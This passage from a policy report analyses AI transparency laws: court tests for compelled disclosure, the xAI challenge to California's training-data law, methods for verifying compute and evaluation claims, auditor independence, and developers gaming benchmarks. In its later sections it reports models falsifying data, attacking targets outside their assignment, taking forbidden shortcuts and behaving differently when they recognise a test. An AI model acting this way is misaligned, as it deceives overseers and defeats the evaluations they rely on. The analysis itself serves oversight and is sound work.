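| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | The law survives |

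The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require such advertisements to mention the costs. For years afterwards, courts usually applied the same test to factual disclosures required of businesses.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* standard to a California law aimed at pregnancy centres that opposed abortion. The law required licensed centres to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court reasoned that the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

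A federal appeals court in Washington had already drawn a similar line in 2015, in a case about "conflict minerals". Companies had to investigate whether metals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of Congo. The court left most of this duty in place, including the report to the SEC, but struck down a requirement for some companies to state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". It held that the lenient test essentially covered only advertising, and that the phrase conveyed moral blame as well as fact. By the same reasoning, a duty to report training compute should be safer than a duty to label a model "potentially catastrophic".

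The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is the most relevant court for California's AI laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court accepted that a company's existing policies might count as commercial speech. But it thought making companies address the state's chosen categories would force them to reveal their opinions on disputed political questions, so it applied strict scrutiny.

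The same court blocked a duty to assess and report the risks that online services pose to children, because the duty required businesses "to opine on" harmful content. Those reports would have gone to the state's attorney general on request and stayed confidential. A court can therefore block a law that demands opinions even if the reports are kept confidential.

This is awkward for SB 53, because a summary of catastrophic risk contains more judgement than a compute figure does. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have also rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists certainly disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. California's best reply is that SB 53 makes developers describe their own policies and tests in their own words, rather than repeat a warning written by the state.

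### When is a trade secret property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on them, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

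The outcome depended on when Monsanto had filed the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978, the law specified in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. A company that filed anyway, in return for permission to sell its product, could not reasonably expect secrecy.

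A legislature should decide what it will publish before developers file anything, and keep to that decision. Even with advance notice, a court may block publication. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have allowed the state to publish cigarette makers' closely guarded ingredient lists. Publishing a training compute total is easier to defend because it reveals much less about how to copy the product.

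### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 is testing both arguments. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Developers may give sizes as ranges. The law covers models released since 2022 and, as LawAI points out, has no exception for trade secrets.

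xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague. A day later, it posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. To get such an order, called a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

xAI's trade-secret claim failed because it was too general. The company argued that differences between companies' datasets could be valuable, but did not allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way (PPC Land, 2026). The judge did accept that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret.

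xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. Extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, for example by telling a customer whether a model was trained on medical data. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court had mostly confined to misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced more evidence, particularly on whether the law demands more than it needs to. He also doubted that the law was too vague, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

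xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused proceedings in his own court. xAI told the appeals judges that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. It is a fair question about AB 2013, because its list of topics is not exhaustive.

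The appeal could affect more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, whereas a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. Supporters of AB 2013 want the court to adopt the lenient test. In a brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compare the summaries to ingredient labels and point out that xAI writes its own and can add any context it likes.

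### Which design is safest in court?

The safest design is a short list of plain facts that developers file with an agency. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information to the state, which publishes it unless it is a trade secret. Judge Bernal read that decision as treating direct publication by a company more strictly than a report to the government, and xAI draws the same distinction in its appeal. *Stolfi* may not keep protecting this design, because an application to put the ruling on hold was pending before the Supreme Court in July.

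Filing with an agency would help most with training compute. The figure is factual, but few customers use it to choose a model, so a state might struggle to defend making developers publish it as consumer information. Evaluation scores are easier to connect to a purchase, at least when they measure something customers care about.

If the agency kept everything confidential, however, researchers could not compare compute with ability across companies, and an understaffed agency might never notice an error that outsiders would have caught. The Oxford website that names overdue clinical trials, for example, depends on a public registry. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief supporting California, argues that transparency laws can break large developers' control over information about their systems. Anthropic's 2025 proposal also favours publishing safety frameworks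 and summaries of test results, although it would not require compute figures or parameter counts.

Confidential filing lets developers describe a weakness in their safeguards without making it public, and lets officials see details that are too sensitive to publish. Kolt and colleagues argue that governments need such information to design good rules and respond to new dangers.

Oregon's approach could keep most of both benefits. Developers would file everything with the agency, which would publish compute bands, parameter counts and test scores by default. To withhold one of these, a developer would have to identify the specific secret and explain how publication would cause harm, much as Judge Bernal expected of xAI. The agency would need a short deadline for deciding these claims, or a developer could keep a figure secret until the model was obsolete by disputing its publication.

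## How can a disclosure be checked?

An agency that receives a compute figure in confidence can't tell from the filing alone whether the figure is true. The agency could compare it with the developer's other documents, inspect the company's records, have an outsider repeat the tests, or demand technical proof of how the developer trained the model. Stronger checks require more access to the company.

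| Check, weakest first | Access needed | A false statement it could catch | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing documents | Filings, and ideally the unredacted versions | A public report rosier than the internal one | A falsehood repeated in every document |
| Interviews and records | Staff, training logs, bills and meter readings | A compute figure that leaves out a stage of training | Records the developer never hands over |
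| Repeating the tests | The model with its safeguards off, and the computing to run it | A dangerous-capability score that is too low | A different model swapped in for the test |
| Technical proof | Saved copies of the model, its training data, and devices in or near the chips | An invented training history | Chips that nobody knows about |

### Comparing documents

Training compute depends on active parameters and training tokens, so an official who has all three figures can catch some false ones by checking them against each other. If a developer reports 500 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens and 4 × 10^25 operations, at least one figure is wrong, because the first two imply 9 × 10^25 operations. This check would miss a developer that understated its compute and lowered the token count to match.

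Developers find it harder to stay consistent across documents written for different readers. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. This kind of mistake is hard to notice without the underlying answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A document check can show that a claim is badly supported even when the claim is true.

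### Bills, chips and electricity

An auditor can check a developer's reported training compute against other companies' records. The run of 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 130 days, which performs about 9 × 10^25 operations, uses 62.4 million chip-hours. If the developer rented the chips at $2 an hour, the cloud provider's invoices should add up to about $125 million, and the auditor can ask the provider for its copies. A developer that reported only half the run would have to explain what it did with the other 31 million chip-hours.

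If the developer owns its chips, the auditor would start from purchase records and serial numbers. The auditor would pick chips at random from the records and look for them in the data centre, to check whether the developer has moved some elsewhere. If 5% were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The auditor should also pick chips in the data centre and look for them in the records, which could reveal undeclared ones. Neither check would reveal a second data centre that the developer kept secret, though the chip maker's shipping records might.

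The electricity company's meter readings provide another check. If each chip draws 700 watts, its share of the rest of the server draws another 500, and cooling and power losses add 20%, the total is 1.44 kilowatts per chip, or about 29 megawatts for all 20,000. Over 130 days (3,120 hours), the run should use about 90 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 8,500 American homes use in a year. The readings should jump by about 29 megawatts when training begins and stay nearly flat for four months, apart from dips when a fault stops the run. A developer that claimed only 2 × 10^25 operations would have to explain what the chips were doing for about 100 of those days.

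Electricity records can't show which side of a threshold a model falls on when it is close. If the chips had run at 50% utilisation, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold, with much the same electricity use. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit could double the operations again. Some of the electricity may also have gone to serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists predicting a workload's power use among the unsolved research problems. Near a threshold, an auditor needs the training logs, which record how many tokens the model processed.

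### Proving how a model was trained

Bills and meters show how much computing a developer could have done, but not which model it trained. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this by having each chip occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. An inspector would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training run that explained each one. Because a large run uses thousands of chips for months, even a small sample would probably include some of the chips it used.

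Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud showed the same year how a developer might prove what data it had used. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training in case the run crashes. Under the proposal, the developer gives the verifier its checkpoints, data and code. The verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the training from there and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently.

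A verifier can check a training run by repeating a small part of it. If there are 1,000 equal intervals between checkpoints and the developer faked one in ten, repeating 22 chosen at random would catch at least one fake about 90% of the time. That takes 2.2% of the original compute, or just under $3 million at $2 a chip-hour. Choi and colleagues also found a shortcut, which relies on the fact that a model predicts text better soon after training on it. The verifier can test whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the data it has supposedly just seen. They tried this on language models that are tiny by today's standards.

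To confirm a compute figure, the verifier must also check the first and last checkpoints of the run. The first should contain random numbers, because otherwise the developer could have started from a model it had already trained and left out that compute. The last should match the model on sale, because otherwise the developer may have hidden a later stage of training. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than ordinary training, because the model's attempts depend on random choices that the developer would have to record.

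Baker and colleagues reviewed these and other methods in July 2025, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification that could each eventually work without the others. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

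They judged whistleblower programmes ready to implement and called interviews relatively simple, with plenty of precedent. Cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Chip makers would have to adopt more secure designs, and someone would have to develop the interception devices and tamper-proof server cases. Verifiers would also need small computing clusters that both sides trust, and ways to spot data or code designed to fool a partial re-run.

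That review was about agreements between states, which might try hard to hide a violation. A domestic regulator has an easier job if the law lets it demand records, question staff under oath and prosecute anyone who forges a log. Logs and bills will usually be enough to check a compute figure.

### Repeating an evaluation

The best check on a test score is to run the test again. An outside evaluator needs the same version of the model, the same tools and the same token budget. To test for dangerous abilities, the evaluator also needs access to the model with its safeguards off.

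Repeating an evaluation once may not be enough to confirm or refute a disclosed result. If a developer reports that its model took over 6 of 40 simulated networks, and an outsider gets 12 of 40 on a fresh set, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With the same success rates on 400 networks each, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. The outsider should also read the developer's transcripts, which may show that the test software failed rather than the model.

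Evaluators should keep some questions unpublished. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record any question the evaluator sends, and that question is no longer secret.

Secure hardware could keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions private during a test. Some chips support confidential computing, which encrypts a program and its data while they are in use, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the questions, and only the scores would come out. The chip would also sign a certificate containing fingerprints of the model and the test. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common because they help with cybersecurity. But they warn of severe security problems, such as untrustworthy suppliers, and think that some existing chips might need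 replacing.

The evaluator must also confirm that it tested the model that customers use. With secure hardware, the developer's servers could produce certificates showing that they run weights with the same fingerprint as the tested model. Without it, the evaluator could send a few thousand identical prompts to both models and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token, if the developer makes those available. The same model can give slightly different results on different chips, but a substituted model should produce larger differences. The check should also cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, because changing them can make the same weights more dangerous.

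### Four levels of assurance

A developer that calls its report "audited" could mean almost any of these checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors label their work with one of four AI Assurance Levels.

Level 1 matches the best of current practice and is the recommended minimum for frontier AI. Level 2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, the auditor would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the developer.

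With labels like these, readers could see whether an auditor had checked a training compute figure against the supplier's bills or only against the developer's own spreadsheet.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond individual models, because a model can cause harm before its release and poor security can undo good test results. Auditors would interview staff and see training processes, governance records and how the company divides its compute. The company could limit the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, who would work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. A conclusion about a model's safeguards, for example, might lapse when the developer replaces them.

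Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could get more business if audits became compulsory, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

### Who pays the auditor?

Enron is the standard example of the risk that arises when auditors depend on their clients for income. The energy company collapsed in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting, and Andersen risked losing both if it challenged the accounts.

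In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees. The act also required a new lead audit partner every five years and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline audit firms.

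AI auditors would have only a few possible clients, so a small firm might not survive losing one. Brundage and colleagues propose protections similar to those in accounting. Auditors would disclose any financial ties they have with developers, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and an oversight board could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

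They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One option is for each large developer to pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose and pay the auditor, so the developer couldn't fire it. Licensing alone, which the FRONTIER Act would require for independent verifiers, is weaker protection, since Andersen's auditors were licensed accountants.

However, strict independence rules make it harder to find qualified evaluators. Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and many of them work for a developer or did so recently. A long waiting period after leaving a developer would exclude some of the best candidates while the profession is still growing.

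### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of how far a voluntary check can go. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews.

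METR had "unprecedented access" to Anthropic's internal data, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It saw measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, so its check relied on records and people rather than on repeating Anthropic's tests.

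METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders could not have established that from public information, because Anthropic doesn't publish its compute figures.

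METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. The public report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

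METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the August report understated the acceleration. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "not yet two". Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. METR published its review on 5 November, more than two months after the period in which the models might have crossed the threshold.

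Readers still have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

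Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would learn a lot from those estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. No independent body decided whether each redaction was necessary. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa. In its updated review of the February report, METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment.

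Some of METR's other work had tighter restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not redact anything. In October, it began giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, but the company can still require some redactions.

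Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A verifier appointed by law would need the power to choose its own questions and finish answering them.

METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to do its work arguably does not meet that standard, even if it takes no money.

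### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows that a figure is false can report it without being granted access. The chance that someone speaks up depends partly on how many people know. If each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a secret known to three people will come out about 14% of the time, and one known to 40 about 87% of the time. Many engineers will know roughly how large a training run was, but only two or three people may know about a test that the developer dropped. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because people who work together influence each other. Baker and colleagues also caution that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how loyal the people involved are.

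Employees must also know what the company reported. If a compute filing is confidential, the engineers who ran the training may never learn that it is wrong. A law could require developers to show each filing to the staff who produced its figures.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

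These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training cluster may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

California's general whistleblower law would protect an engineer who reports a reasonable suspicion that the company has broken the law. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish compute figures, so a false figure might not break any law. SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees, which leaves contractors and outside evaluators in a weaker position. They also don't cover an employee who goes to a journalist.

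An employee of a listed company could instead tell the SEC about a false statement made to investors. The SEC pays eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, whereas SB 53 offers no reward. A compute disclosure law could at least protect everyone who produces or checks a required figure, including contractors and outside evaluators.

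## How could developers game evaluation disclosure?

A developer can mislead readers with accurate figures by choosing which results to report, which version of the model to test and how hard to test it. An auditor who checks only the published numbers would miss this.

### Picking the best of many scores

Developers could test many variants of a model privately, publish the best one's score and drop the rest. Companies were able to do this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by having users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to count the variants that companies were testing privately. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

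This helps a company even if all its variants are equally good. Every score contains random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. A variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, so the chance that at least one of 27 does is about 46% (1 − 0.977^27). On average, the best of 27 scores about two standard errors above its true level.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

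LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it objects that a simulation in the paper, which showed much larger gains, used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. The objection has some force, since the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also points out correctly that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, but a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

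LMArena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is good for users. That is fair if the company releases the winning variant and the site keeps collecting votes. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. But a score in a system card gets no fresh votes, so any luck in it stays there. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had questioned how the site treated its models.)

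Meta also entered a different model on LMArena from the one it released. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to human voters, as quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*. The released version ranked 32nd, according to *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. Meta denied boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, then its departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports his remark, also notes that he had hardly been involved with Meta's language models for years.

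It is less clear how often developers choose whole benchmarks to make their models look better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers publicise and on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of gaming. The paper counted a benchmark as publicised if any leading developer had ever reported a score on it, so the comparison would probably miss a company that left out one bad result.

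Developers can also have innocent reasons for not reporting a score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MMLU, an old test of general knowledge on which several models score above 90%. A developer might drop a test because it is too easy, it costs too much or the result is embarrassing. A law could require developers to explain why they dropped any test that they reported for their previous model.

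Developers can also change scores after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The model's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and returned to 4.2% the next day. The mathematics score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Some changes favoured Anthropic, so this doesn't look like simple manipulation. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which left readers unable to judge whether chance could explain the change.

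### When a low score is convenient

Developers want their models to score high on coding tests and low on tests for dangerous capabilities. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that commercial pressure leads companies to design safety tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch, rather than to find as many failures as possible. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can come from a safe model, or from a dangerous one that the developer gave poor tools, little time and few attempts.

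Safety frameworks often leave room for weak elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only half marks on this point. The framework included a commitment to avoid underestimating the model and listed suitable techniques, such as extra training and tool use, but it did not show that these would match a real attacker's efforts.

The number of runs matters most when the behaviour is rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo ran the same test only 100 times on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which was enough because that model falsified data in 36 of them. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

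Small changes in the instructions can affect results as much. In simulated hacking exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It did so in two of 500 runs when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI published both results. A developer that published only the second would have reported an accurate rate that was 30 times lower.

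Testing an early version is harder to judge. Apollo had three days with a "near-final" version of Astra, which may have behaved just like the finished one, but later training can add abilities or change behaviour. A report should therefore include what the developer changed after the test and whether anyone repeated the test.

Developers can also use selective reporting to make a model look less dangerous. Suppose a model can complete 25% of dangerous tasks of a certain kind, and its developer runs 27 separate tests of 100 tasks each. The lowest score will be about 17% on average. If the danger threshold is 20%, the developer can publish only that score and report that the model stayed below the threshold.

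A disclosure rule has to guard against both inflated and deflated scores, because a high score on a hacking test, for example, can impress security companies and worry regulators. If a law required only the best score, a developer could run a coding test 50 times and advertise the luckiest result. A developer required to report only the average could lower its score on a test of dangerous capabilities by adding runs with weak setups. The law should require developers to report every run in a registered set, along with its setup. Advertised scores could use the average at the settings customers get, while safety decisions would use the strongest setup, with enough attempts to limit the role of luck.

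Disclosure rules also need to cover the comparison model. After the launch, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's advance look smaller. OpenAI later told Forlini that it was considering reversing the change because the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy.

### Test questions in the training data

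A model trained on a test's questions and answers may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Researchers call this contamination. It often happens by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of public text and code.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were questioned by another model and could each reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem word for word for some of the problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after an audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of SWE-bench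 Pro's tasks were broken. A statute that named either benchmark would soon have required a misleading score, so a regulator should be able to update the list of required benchmarks.

A developer can also get the questions from a test's writers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and that OpenAI's role became public only on the day it announced o3's score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the test. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of the score couldn't know the agreement existed. A report should disclose who paid for a test and who had the answers, and an independent party should keep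 part of the test from the developer.

Models with internet access can find leaked answers during a test. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported finding 11 such cases in BrowseComp, a test of web research. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but a dated correction like this lets readers see what changed and why.

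### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, according to the system card described in *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic withheld full results from one group of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

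The problem has grown since then. At one high reasoning setting, 41% of Apollo's samples from GPT-6 Astra showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested. At the highest setting, 51% did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI suggests treating tests much like contaminated ones when a model reasons about being tested.

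Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that recognising a test influenced a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. A quick outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark. The post describes its findings as "very tentative".

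Developers usually don't cause a model to recognise that it is being tested, but this recognition can make the model look safer than it is. A report should state how often the model seemed to recognise each test and how its behaviour changed when it did. Anthropic had good reason to distrust the Haiku results, but a law should still require developers to file such results with a warning, because otherwise they could use the same reason to drop any inconvenient test.

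### Complying on paper

A developer can file every required document and still tell readers very little. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" in its ability to monitor models unless it has new ways to show that they are aligned. OpenAI doesn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise. A law can require a number, a date or a named test for every commitment that a release depends on.

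Developers can hide a bad result in a long report as well as in a vague one. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review by someone who regularly reads these documents, calls the card "giant" and skims the parts that hadn't changed much. Even specialists may pay little attention to a bad result on page 200. Developers could list every registered test in one standard table at the front, with thresholds and failures, and explain them later.

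A developer could also delay disclosure by calling a new model a "research preview", giving it to a million people and promising a full report when the model is finished. The label shouldn't help in California, because the model would still count as deployed. But a law that exempted products still in testing would encourage this tactic, much as a compute threshold encourages developers to split up training. Any exemption should limit the number of users and expire on a set date.

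A developer could also loosen its framework just before a launch. California gives developers 30 days to publish a material change, so a company could raise a danger threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. A better rule would hold each model to the framework in force when the developer registered its tests. The developer could tighten the framework at any time, but a looser version would apply only to tests registered after it was published. This rule would sometimes delay a developer that had set a threshold too low by mistake.

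### Which counter-rules are worth their cost?

| Rule | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before the test | Choosing the threshold or main measure after seeing the score | Slower projects and more paperwork |
| Reporting of all runs | Publishing only the luckiest or lowest score | Large logs, and a reason to run fewer tests |
| Minimum elicitation | Feeble tests of dangerous abilities | Computing and staff time; the standard needs regular updates |
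| Version identifiers | Testing one model and releasing another | Very little |
| Random re-tests | Scores that nobody else can reproduce | Qualified evaluators, access to the model and fresh questions |

Version identifiers are the easiest to justify. They would have shown that Meta released a different model from the one it entered on the leaderboard, and a developer can produce one in minutes by computing a digital fingerprint of the model.

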